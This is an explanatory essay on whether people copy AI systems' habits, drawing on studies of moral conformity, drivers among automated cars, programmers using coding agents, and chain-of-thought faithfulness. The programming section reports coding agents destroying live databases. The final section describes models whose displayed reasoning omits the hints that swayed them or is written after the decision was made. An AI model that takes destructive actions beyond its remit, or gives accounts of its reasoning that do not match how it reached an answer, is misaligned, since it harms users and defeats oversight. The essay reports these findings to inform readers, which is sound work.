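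An AI seems to influence people much more when it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave people moral dilemmas to answer after hearing from a group of actors, an AI that only stated its choice, or an AI that also explained its choice in a sentence or two. The actors and both AIs gave answers that most people would reject. The AI that explained its choice influenced people about as much as the actors did, while the one that gave no reasons had less effect.

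Participants said their answers aloud and also wrote them down privately. Among those who had heard the actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with fewer than 3 percent with either AI. People often agreed with the actors only for show, but felt no need to do so with an AI. Researchers who record only public answers may therefore mistake politeness for copying. However, the AI's explanations were closer to persuasion than to example, so the answers it gave without explanation are better evidence of how an example affects people.

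Adults' resistance may also weaken as machines become more common. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. AI agents made up between zero and three-quarters of each group. In each round, players wrote a description, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. When only three players were AI agents, the agents tended to move toward the people's wording. When at least a third of the players were agents, people moved further toward the agents' wording than the agents moved toward theirs.

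The content of the descriptions also changed. Groups with few agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those with mostly agents listed triangles and squares. When agents made up half the players or fewer, people were less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written. When agents made up three-quarters, that reluctance disappeared, even though people liked the group's final description less.

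The similarity score encouraged players to match each other, an incentive that drivers on a motorway don't have. The group with the most agents also contained only six people, and the agents were still playing in the final round. The experiment therefore shows that people will adapt to machines that outnumber them when they need to coordinate, but it doesn't show that they keep the habit afterwards.

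### What makes a behaviour spread

People are more likely to copy a machine when they can see that it succeeds. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, learners copied either the best scorer in the previous generation or someone at random. When a strategy was very hard for people to discover, adding machines helped it survive only among learners who copied the best scorer. Copying whoever succeeds can spread an unsafe act just as well as a safe one.

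The behaviour also has to be easy to learn. In pilot versions of the network game, people couldn't pick up strategies that required a long and exact series of moves. They found the simplest strategies by themselves, so they had nothing to learn from the machines. But people only have to learn the part of a behaviour they can see. Any driver can close up to the car in front, so difficulty doesn't protect people from copying that.

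People copy a machine more when they are exposed to it repeatedly, especially if it behaves the same way each time. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker AI model for a third of the players, it had less influence than the stronger one because its wording changed more from round to round. A widely used system can also influence people who never use it. In a simulated social network, Yakura and colleagues gave one speaker a fixed preference for a word. When that speaker was unusually well connected, the word spread much further than it did from an ordinary member, and it reached members who had never had direct contact with the speaker.

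Exposure can also make people avoid a behaviour once they associate it with machines, as may have happened with *delve*. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, such as *boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase*, remained more common than before. But OpenAI's later models also used *delve* less, so people may have dropped the word partly because they were seeing it less often.

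## Driving: following distance, assertiveness and good example

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), one 15 metres behind the other, when the front car brakes hard. Whether they collide depends largely on how soon the rear car starts to brake. The rear car passes any point on the road half a second after the front car, and this gap is called its time headway.

When two cars travel at 30 metres a second with a 15-metre gap and the one in front brakes, an automated car behind it that reacts in 0.1 seconds covers 3 metres before braking. If both cars slow by 7 metres a second every second, they need the same braking distance, so the automated car stops with 12 metres to spare. A driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds covers 24 metres before braking, 9 more than the gap. By then the car in front is 5.6 metres a second slower (7 × 0.8). That difference remains while both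 cars brake, so the driver hits the car in front at a relative speed of 5.6 metres a second, or about 20 km/h. With a headway of 1.1 seconds, or 33 metres, the same driver stops in time.

The reaction times and headways in this example come from *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022), a study that used them to program the traffic in a simulator at the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. Real drivers' reaction times vary much more. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers* (Zhang, Masoud and Masoud) cites measured times from 0.3 to 2.4 seconds. The table adds a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, perhaps after glancing at the radio.

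| Headway | Gap at 30 m/s | Automated car (0.1 s) | Alert driver (0.8 s) | Distracted driver (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 9 m | Stops with 6 m to spare | Hits at 5.6 m/s | Hits at 10.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | Stops with 12 m to spare | Hits at 5.6 m/s | Hits at 10.5 m/s |
| 1.1 s | 33 m | Stops with 30 m to spare | Stops with 9 m to spare | Hits at 10.5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | Stops with 57 m to spare | Stops with 36 m to spare | Stops with 15 m to spare |

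If both cars have the same speed and the same brakes, a driver needs a headway at least as long as their reaction time, whatever the speed. In practice they need more. A driver who brakes at only 6 metres per second squared needs almost 11 metres extra, so even the alert driver, following at 33 metres, would hit the car ahead. The table includes only the clear road between the two cars, but researchers often include the length of the car in front, which adds about 0.15 seconds of headway at this speed.

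### Driving beside close-following vehicles

A platoon is a line of vehicles following each other closely under automatic control. Gouy and colleagues asked 30 people to follow a vehicle along a simulated motorway. Platoons of trucks drove beside them with a headway of 0.3 seconds in one condition and 1.4 seconds in another, and a third condition had no platoons. Drivers kept shorter average and minimum headways beside the tightly spaced trucks than beside the widely spaced ones. They also spent more time within one second of the vehicle ahead, where an alert driver has almost no margin.

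The trucks were automated in both platoon conditions, so drivers must have been responding to the spacing. The effect did not carry over when drivers switched from one kind of platoon to the other. This suggests that drivers soon stop copying a platoon after it has gone, but on a motorway full of platoons they would keep meeting new ones.

Drivers seem to copy more when they can see the platoons well. *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Gouy and others with platoons of cars, which are less conspicuous than trucks. Drivers came close to the shortest headway they were normally willing to keep, but did not go below it.

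They also describe a simulator study by Schoenmakers, Yang and Farah, in which people drove next to a lane reserved for automated vehicles. Drivers followed the vehicle ahead more closely when only road markings separated the lanes. When a barrier partly hid the platoons of automated vehicles, drivers left gaps only marginally different from those in ordinary traffic. This is the result one would expect if drivers were copying what they saw, though a barrier also changes how a road feels to drive on.

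In an experiment by Razmi Rad and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 51 people drove along a three-lane motorway three times. On the first drive, every other vehicle had a human driver. On the other two, in random order, 43 percent of the vehicles were automated and travelled in platoons of two or three, with headways of 0.3 seconds. The platoons used all three lanes on one of these drives, and the left lane was reserved for them on the other.

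Platoons scattered through the traffic did not significantly affect how closely drivers followed the car ahead. With the reserved lane, drivers followed 0.128 seconds closer on average, or 3.6 metres at the 100 km/h speed limit. They also accepted gaps up to 12.7 percent shorter when joining from an on-ramp. When they were within three seconds of the car ahead, they spent 43 percent of the time at 1.5 seconds or less, compared with 36 percent in all-human traffic and 33 percent in mixed traffic.

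The all-human drive always came first, so some of the change in the later drives could reflect growing familiarity with the simulator. Familiarity doesn't explain why the two later drives differed from each other. But the researchers told people before the reserved-lane drive that platoons would be using that lane, while in mixed traffic nobody could tell which cars were automated. Drivers may have responded to seeing more platoons together, or to knowing what they were.

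De Zwart and colleagues reported a larger effect. Participants drove the same route with none, half or all of the surrounding vehicles automated, in random order. The automated cars kept a headway of 0.5 seconds, and the simulated human drivers kept 1.1 seconds. The participants' median headway was 2.09 seconds with no automated cars, 1.70 with half and 1.35 with all, according to *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026).

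An alert driver can still stop in time with a headway of 1.35 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have been safe at the first two median headways but not at the third. Drivers can therefore lose their protection against a moment's inattention even if they never follow as closely as the automated vehicles do.

The automated cars in this experiment looked like the other cars, so participants weren't acting on beliefs about automation. But the automated cars also held their speed more steadily, which made them easier to follow closely. As the number of automated cars rose, the median difference in speed between participants and the car ahead shrank from 1.31 to 0.23 metres a second. Some participants may have followed more closely because the traffic had become more predictable. The experiment was also small, since 15 of the 32 participants felt too sick to finish.

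### After drivers take back the wheel

Louw and colleagues at the University of Leeds measured carryover in 28 people who drove through a simulated town with a 40 mph speed limit. The drivers first followed a car manually, then let the automation follow at a headway of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, and then took over again.

Drivers' average headway was 3.78 seconds before they used the automation and 2.7 seconds afterwards. It fell by 1.25 seconds after they used the automation's shorter headway setting and by 0.9 seconds after the longer one. Part of the overall drop may have come from getting used to the simulator, because the first manual drive always came before the automation and nobody drove manually throughout. The difference between the two settings is stronger evidence of copying, because each person experienced both and the researchers varied the order.

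An earlier German experiment did include a comparison group of 22 people who drove by hand throughout. Another 19 drove by hand, spent 33 kilometres in an automated car 0.3 seconds behind the one ahead, and then drove by hand again. Their average headway fell from 2.7 to 2.1 seconds, and some individuals went as low as 0.5. After about ten kilometres, they were back to roughly the headway they had kept just before the automated stretch. Headways did not shorten in the comparison group, although that group took part later and at a different university.

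Ten kilometres takes only six minutes at motorway speed, but those six minutes are a bad time to follow closely. Louw and colleagues point out that people who do other things during automated driving often miss warning signs or respond late when they take over.

The carryover has at least two possible explanations. A short gap may come to look normal after half an hour behind the same vehicle, or drivers may conclude that close following is safe because nothing went wrong. Louw and colleagues favour the second explanation. The quick recovery in the German experiment perhaps fits the first better, since drivers had no accident or near miss that would have made close following seem unsafe.

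Some of the effect in Leeds may have an even simpler explanation. A driver who takes over close behind another car has to slow down to open the gap, and may not bother. Headways fell by 1.23 seconds when a car was in front at the moment of takeover, compared with 0.92 seconds when the driver met a new one a little later. But since drivers also followed more closely behind cars they met only after taking over, keeping the gap the automation had left can't be the whole explanation.

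Half of the participants played a search game on a screen while the automation drove. They shortened their following distance as much as those who were free to watch the road, which is surprising if people copy what they see. But the players may have glanced up occasionally, and everyone saw the car ahead for a few seconds while taking over control.

After the 0.5-second setting, 84 percent of drivers disagreed that the automation had kept a safe distance, and 92 percent said they hadn't kept the same distance themselves. Their own headways were indeed still much longer than the automation's, but had moved towards a headway that most of the drivers considered unsafe.

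Louw and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep longer headways so that drivers don't pick up unsafe ones. Their experiment does not show how long those headways should be, because it did not test a setting as long as the drivers' own. Even the 1.5-second setting was less than half the headway drivers had chosen for themselves, and it also led them to shorten theirs.

### When shorter gaps have other causes

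In some experiments, drivers did not adjust their headway towards that of the cars around them. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, put 18 people in a simulator in Gothenburg. Each drove along a motorway and joined one from a ramp, once among human-driven cars and once among automated ones. The automated cars drove cautiously and generally kept longer gaps than the human-driven ones.

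On the motorway, participants' average gap rose from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds when they were among automated cars, as expected if people copy them. On the ramp it fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds. The researchers suggest that slow automated cars had filled the lane beside the ramp, so participants had to squeeze in between them. In every situation, some participants closed up and others dropped back. Each drive lasted only one to three minutes, so they had little time to pick up a habit, but the ramp result shows that the layout of the traffic can affect following distance more than copying does.

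A change in the mix of vehicles can also be mistaken for a change in how people drive. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator with different shares of automated trucks in traffic. As that share rose from 20 to 80 percent, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent.

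Drivers left more room overall because they spent more of their following time behind trucks, where they always left more room. That share rose from 8 to 48 percent, while their gaps behind cars and behind trucks stayed the same. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that people were learning from the trucks to keep their distance.

This experiment is a weak test of copying, because the program aimed for a three-second headway between trucks, close to what the participants already kept. But the same error could also occur in the opposite direction. If automated vehicles replaced trucks with cars, people would follow more closely on average without any change in their habits.

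Recordings from real roads raise similar problems. Zhang and colleagues used data from test cars run by the taxi company Lyft and found that people kept shorter and less variable headways behind an automated car than behind a human driver. Some of the pairs with a human driver in front came from a different set of recordings, made on other roads, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three other explanations for such findings, also using Lyft data. The recordings may have caught automated and human-driven cars in different traffic conditions. Automated cars may drive more steadily, which lets anyone behind them follow more closely. They may also differ from human drivers in other ways, such as how they typically accelerate or brake. By comparing similar situations and running simulations, the researchers found that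 all three contributed to the shorter headways. A change in drivers' behaviour can therefore explain at most part of the difference.

Even that part isn't necessarily copying. If an automated car leaves a long gap and the driver behind it follows closely, that driver is doing the opposite of the car.

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a car's appearance from the effect of its driving style. In their simulator, 47 people encountered vehicles that looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style, in all four combinations. The researchers concluded that people follow automated vehicles more closely. The differences were largest when the vehicle looked automated, however it drove, which suggests that people were responding to what they believed about it. But these differences were small, and a comparison of median headways across the four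 combinations found no reliable differences.

### Taking advantage of a cautious car

People may treat a car differently if they believe it drives itself, even when it drives exactly as a person would. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, with 18 men driving their own cars on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional driver drove the test car on every run. On some runs, the car had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands.

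As the test car approached, participants signalled the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of it. When they thought the car was driving itself, they accepted significantly shorter gaps and moved back in closer to it after overtaking. Half followed it at a longer headway than they kept behind the same car without its disguise, and half at a shorter one, with no reliable difference overall.

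Before the last few runs, some participants read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The shortest gap they would accept then fell from an average of 8.8 seconds to 7.6. Participants who read that the car might miss things showed no reliable change. The men only signalled with a hand, so they risked nothing by choosing a short gap. Most of them had technical jobs. But the car drove the same way with or without the sticker, so participants had no new behaviour to copy.

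Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo in the recordings of ordinary traffic that Alhuraish and colleagues studied may have been counting on it in the same way. Their median speed was 51.7 km/h, compared with 37.7 km/h for drivers who cut in front of human drivers. The Waymos then slowed down more than human drivers did, by a median of 2.4 km/h compared with 1.4 km/h, which helped restore their safety margin. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a game theory analysis predicting that if a car always gives way, the best choice for everyone around it is to take the gap.

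Researchers can distinguish taking advantage of cautious cars from copying by watching how people drive around other cars. A driver who has copied a car that follows closely will follow any car closely, whereas one who takes advantage of cautious cars accepts shorter gaps only in front of those cars, and has to recognise them first. The SWOV participants couldn't have been exploiting the automated cars' caution, since those cars weren't cautious and looked like all the others.

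A company whose cars suffer from exploitation might make them less willing to give way, which also changes the example they set.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has already moved in that direction. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, he said, the cars used to wait behind a delivery truck blocking the lane, but now they cross the double yellow line to get past it, as a human driver would.

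Whether another driver can safely copy that depends on what they can see. A Waymo has sensors on its roof and around its body, and it checks the oncoming lane before it pulls out. A driver behind it may see little more than the back of the Waymo and the truck. If they follow it round, they are relying on a check the Waymo made a few seconds earlier, and an oncoming car may have appeared since.

Fast starts at traffic lights raise the same problem. Bindley describes Waymos accelerating hard as soon as a light turns green. In the SWOV simulator, the automated cars reacted to a green light in 0.1 seconds and the simulated human drivers in 1.6. Participants waiting beside automated cars pressed the accelerator and reached full acceleration sooner. An automated car can check the junction for someone running the red light and still start almost at once, but a person who moves off because the next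 car has moved may not have looked. De Zwart and colleagues also cite research linking aggressive acceleration with a higher risk of crashing.

However, human drivers already made many of these manoeuvres. People in San Francisco drove round delivery trucks long before Waymo did, so a few more examples may make little difference. Robotaxis could have more influence when they do something that people don't already do. One regular passenger told Bindley that Waymos get closer to other cars than a human driver would, and that she sometimes thinks, "Ooh that was really close."

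*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymos were in 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies have to report many minor incidents that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 percent less often.

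That last figure is reassuring about the drivers around Waymos. If people often followed the cars too closely, or the cars often braked unpredictably, we would expect more rear-end crashes. But the study counts against Waymo only the crashes that involved one of its cars. If a driver sees a Waymo squeeze through a gap and crashes the next day trying the same thing, that crash is added to the human drivers' total and makes Waymo look safer by comparison. A low crash rate also doesn't show that the same manoeuvres are safe for drivers without a Waymo's reactions and sensors.

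None of the field results from Waymo, Lyft or the Dutch road shows that people in robotaxi cities have begun to drive like robotaxis. The recordings capture a few moments near an automated car, not how the same people drove later. To detect copying, researchers could record how people drive when no robotaxi is near, before and after the service arrives, and compare them with drivers in a similar city without robotaxis.

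Until someone does this, the case for copying on the road rests on simulator studies, in which drivers face no danger from a crash. Chen and colleagues cite one study that found no significant difference between the headways people chose in a simulator and on the road. They also cite work in which simulator drivers responded more slowly and braked less than drivers in real traffic. The direction of an effect in a simulator is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size in seconds.

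### Law-abiding cars as a good example

If drivers copy automated cars, they might copy good habits too. Keeping to the speed limit is safe to copy because it requires no special reflexes. If enough automated cars did so, other drivers might come to treat the limit as normal.

The SWOV experiment shows that drivers adjust their speed to the cars around them, but it doesn't show that people who speed will slow down. Its published version, *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), reports that as the share of automated cars rose, participants' speed varied less and came closer to the limit. According to the earlier working paper, their average speed was below the limit in every condition and rose with the share of automated cars, so they came closer to the limit by speeding up.

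The drivers who most need a good example may be the least likely to follow it. De Zwart and colleagues describe a study that divided drivers in ordinary traffic into four groups by speed and found signs that those in the two middle groups were matching their speed to nearby vehicles. Another study they cite suggests that this kind of influence depends on how many others are behaving the same way, so a few robotaxis might have little effect.

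Law-abiding cars can also slow people down without teaching them anything. On a road with one lane in each direction, everyone behind a car driving at the speed limit has to drive at the limit too, but they may speed up again as soon as it turns off. The car makes the road safer for a while, but only by blocking the drivers behind it, and it doesn't affect anyone else.

Some drivers resent cars that set a good example. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she didn't want to be behind a Waymo that came to a complete stop on a quiet street with nobody around. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. She said she rolls through stop signs herself, but only when it is safe.

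Developers also can't choose which parts of a car's driving people will copy. SWOV's automated cars held a steady, legal speed but drove half a second behind the car in front. Participants driving among them drove more steadily and also followed more closely.

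## Programming habits

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, editing files and running commands. It can rewrite half a project, find that nothing works, and restore the old version a minute later. A programmer who does the same on a system that customers are using may not have an old version to restore.

Programmers can acquire much of what makes an agent's habits safe, unlike drivers, who can't acquire an automated car's reflexes. A habit that is safe to copy in one workplace may therefore be dangerous to copy in another.

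### What makes an agent's habits safe

An agent often works in a disposable copy of the project, so if it ruins the copy, the programmer can make another. A sandbox also limits what the agent can reach outside the copy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox as boundaries within which the company's model, Claude, can work freely.

After every change, the agent can also rerun the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the software still does what it should. This lets it find many mistakes while it's still obvious which change caused them. It can reread much of the code in the time a person takes to read a few pages. If it has chosen a bad approach, it can write a new version in minutes, whereas a person might lose two days' work.

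An agent without these supports can do as much damage as a careless person, and faster. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent destroyed a live database it had mistaken for the test version, and that backups saved only part of the data. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data to a coding agent in nine seconds.

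### Four habits that need those supports

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) points out that language models tend to change parts of a text or program that nobody asked them to change. An agent that rewrites 2,000 lines to fix one fault can reread them all and run the tests. A person who does this by hand can't keep so many changes in mind, and colleagues are unlikely to check them all carefully. Without good tests, new mistakes may not appear for weeks, and they could be anywhere in the 2,000 lines.

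Running commands without review is dangerous because a command takes effect at once. One wrong folder name in a routine clean-up can delete a whole project. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns users of its coding agent not to skip permission checks outside isolated environments. In August 2026 the company stopped asking many subscribers to approve each action and instead had a separate program block risky ones. Someone watching a user would see the commands run one after another, but not the checks.

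Agents can also add packages freely. A package is code that other people wrote and maintain, and adding one often takes a single line. An agent can install five in a disposable copy, try each and keep the best. A programmer who installs five on their own computer may give strangers' code access to everything on it, and any packages that stay in the project will need updates for years.

Junior programmers used to ask a senior colleague which package to use. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how AI affects junior developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts such questions no longer reached senior staff, because AI answered them. A senior colleague might have pointed out that the project didn't need another package.

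When something goes wrong, a program normally reports an error and may stop. Programmers can write code that "catches" the error so that the program keeps going. If an online shop's software catches every error, it may fail to save an order and still show the customer a thank-you message. A person who relies on error messages won't notice the failure because none appears, but an agent can discover it by running a test that looks for the saved order.

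This last habit is risky for agents too, because catching an error can also let a poor test pass. It's less clear how common the habit is. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) compared code from five older models with human code for the same tasks. It found 24 kinds of difference in style, some of them in error handling, but overall the models' code was about as robust as the human code.

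### A hundred unreviewed commands

A hypothetical example shows how much the disposable copy matters. Suppose a programmer runs 100 commands without reading them, and 1 percent of such commands are destructive. Repairing the damage takes two minutes in a disposable copy and eight hours on a live system. Reading each command first would take ten seconds, and we can assume for now that it would catch every destructive one.

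| | Disposable copy | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by not reading | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Expected time spent on repairs | 2 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Overall result | 15 minutes gained | 463 minutes lost |

The programmer has a 37 percent chance of getting through all 100 commands without damage (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), so more than a third of the people who copied the habit on a live system would have no reason to regret it at first. The habit would break even there only if fewer than about one command in 2,900 were destructive.

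The 1 percent isn't an estimate of how often real commands do damage. The nearest real figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify almost a million agent actions. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but that included harmless actions such as emailing a customer.

Real people also miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which the researchers had replaced with something clearly dangerous. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain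 why it was replacing human approval. But Anthropic's ordinary users also approved 97 percent of requests.

If the programmer in the example caught only 13.6 percent of destructive commands, reading all 100 commands would take 17 minutes and save about 65 minutes of repairs on the live system. That is still worthwhile, but it would leave almost seven hours of expected repairs, so using a disposable copy protects the programmer far better than reading the commands does.

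As users gain experience, they also give agents more freedom. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many were still watching. These figures measure reliance on the agent and don't show whether people also became less careful with commands they type themselves.

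### Changing names on GitHub

The largest studies of whether human code is changing look at how programmers name things, such as whether they call a value `ml` or `max_length`. *code_transformed* first had AI models solve programming problems and rewrite human solutions from before 2020. The models used longer names than people did, and more names with words joined by underscores.

The researchers then looked for the same changes in 22,074 GitHub projects linked to scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. In Python projects, the share of function names in the underscore style rose from 40.7 percent in early 2023 to 49.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. (A function is a named piece of a program that does one job.) The researchers averaged the figures within each project first, so a few huge projects couldn't produce the result. However, some of the trends had started before AI assistants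 became common.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* measured the variety of naming styles in about 1.1 million projects in six languages. It described the names used in each project with 27 numbers, such as their average length and the share that contained digits, and calculated the average distance between projects from the same quarter. In Python, that distance fell by 19.7 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Variety also fell among the newest projects in the other five languages, though in JavaScript it had fallen and risen before the latest drop.

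The researchers also compared new projects whose change records mentioned an AI tool with projects whose records didn't. In Python, function names averaged 16 characters in the first group and 13.7 in the second, and 80.2 percent used underscores, compared with 73.2 percent. In Java, where programmers usually mark each new word with a capital letter, projects that mentioned AI used capitals more often. Projects that mentioned AI seem to follow each language's own custom more closely, rather than one style for all languages.

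Neither study rules out that AI wrote the names itself. *code_transformed* didn't measure how much of the code came from AI. The six-language study relied only on change records, and programmers may use AI without mentioning it there or mention it for another reason. To test whether people are copying AI, researchers could compare the names the same people chose in supervised contests where AI is banned, before and after they began using an assistant.

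Even if people are copying the names, it is unlikely to harm them, because a name like `max_length` is just as clear when a person types it as when a machine does. Programmers may lose some variety, although in five of the six languages, projects still had more similar names when their owners had worked together or shared collaborators.

### Working without the assistant

Several recent experiments tested what programmers could do after an AI had helped them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without it. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

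The biggest difference was in debugging, or finding and fixing faults. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask questions.

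*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a similar pattern among beginners. In its experiment, 55 students had three short programs to complete, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the programs, compared with 69 percent for the web search group, but remembered less about them. They scored 41 percent against 53 on a test immediately afterwards, and 39 against 52 two days later. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group had probably taken in less to begin with.

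In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a small game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent built better games but understood their own code much less well. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group because they started from better code, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code.

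These experiments measured what people failed to learn, not whether they picked up the AI's habits. To test that, researchers could randomly give programmers an assistant whose code catches every error or one whose code lets errors show, then take the assistant away and compare how the two groups handle errors in their own code.

But the results do bear on how dangerous copying would be. A programmer who makes a large rewrite or hides an error needs strong debugging skills when something breaks, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging. Beginners who learn from generated code may therefore see an agent's riskiest habits every day while getting less practice at fixing the problems those habits cause.

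People can use AI and still practise programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising programming, and linked them to contests that ban AI. The results suggest that those who qualify use AI alongside practice, while those who use it in place of practice are screened out. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom described learning new skills with AI, though the survey didn't test those skills.

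### Security habits

Programmers who work with AI may also stop thinking about security while they write code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in the interview. Only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that the AI's code accepted whatever user ID came with a request, so any user could have edited anyone else's profile.

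The researchers concluded that engineers now think about security mainly during code review, when they are often short of time. But the researchers didn't watch anyone work without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. None of them produced a fully secure program either way, even though they knew their code would be assessed for security. Insecure code from someone who uses AI is therefore weak evidence that they learned carelessness from it.

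If AI taught careless habits, we might expect engineers who had always worked with it to do worst. Bappy and colleagues found no reliable difference between these engineers and those who had started their careers before such tools existed, but with only 14 people in the study, they could easily have missed one.

### Habits worth copying

Some of an agent's habits are good for people too. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers worked on a program with or without AI, and other developers then changed it by hand. The second group didn't find AI-assisted code reliably easier or harder to change. When the first developer habitually used AI, the code was in better condition even after someone else had worked on it. But the first developer's skill in Java made a bigger difference, and the experiment didn't test whether the second developers learned anything from the code.

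Clear names and the habit of writing tests are both worth copying. People take longer than agents to write tests, but the tests work equally well for both. Tests also make other habits safer to copy, since a programmer with good tests can find out within minutes that a large rewrite has broken something. But the tests have to check results, and a programmer who copies only the number of tests may end up with hundreds that pass whatever the program does.

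## Reasoning shortcuts and confident answers

A programmer who picks up a habit from a coding agent can at least run the program to see whether it works, but someone who picks up a way of reasoning from a chatbot often has no similar test. They get a confident answer within seconds and see little of how the chatbot reached it.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving even a brief, firm answer, and they can produce pages of them in the time a person takes to reread the question. The answer may also draw on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person who answers just as briefly and firmly may not have done any comparable reasoning or reading.

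### Are the displayed steps the real ones?

Some systems show users the chain of thought or a summary of it. Those steps may not be what produced the answer, so copying them may not be safer than copying the short answer.

Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model then wrongly picks B, a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of them, neither the chain of thought nor the final answer mentioned the hint.

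Other tests have given much worse results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and others in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 percent of the time. The scoring method also matters. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall share of faithful responses was either 69.7 or 82.6 percent, depending on which classifier judged them. No single figure is reliable, but a reader can't assume that the reasoning steps a model shows are complete.

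The steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the written steps. A worked solution might give 7 × 8 as 54 but end with a total calculated from the correct value, 56. A student who followed the steps would get the wrong answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and others that models can keep writing reasoning steps long after they have committed to an answer. Someone who copied this pattern would decide first and then write a page of reasons, which would look careful but couldn't correct a bad decision.

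Models rely on their written steps more for some tasks than for others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors into chains of thought and checked whether they affected the text that followed. It concluded that the role of the steps depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that the steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well on the task. A chain of thought is therefore probably a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to how it solved an easy one.

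If the reader can verify every step, it matters little how the model found the answer, because a valid proof is valid however it was found. Copying the model's apparent method, such as which clues to look for and when to stop looking, is risky because the displayed steps may have left out the clue that decided the answer.

### Answering at once

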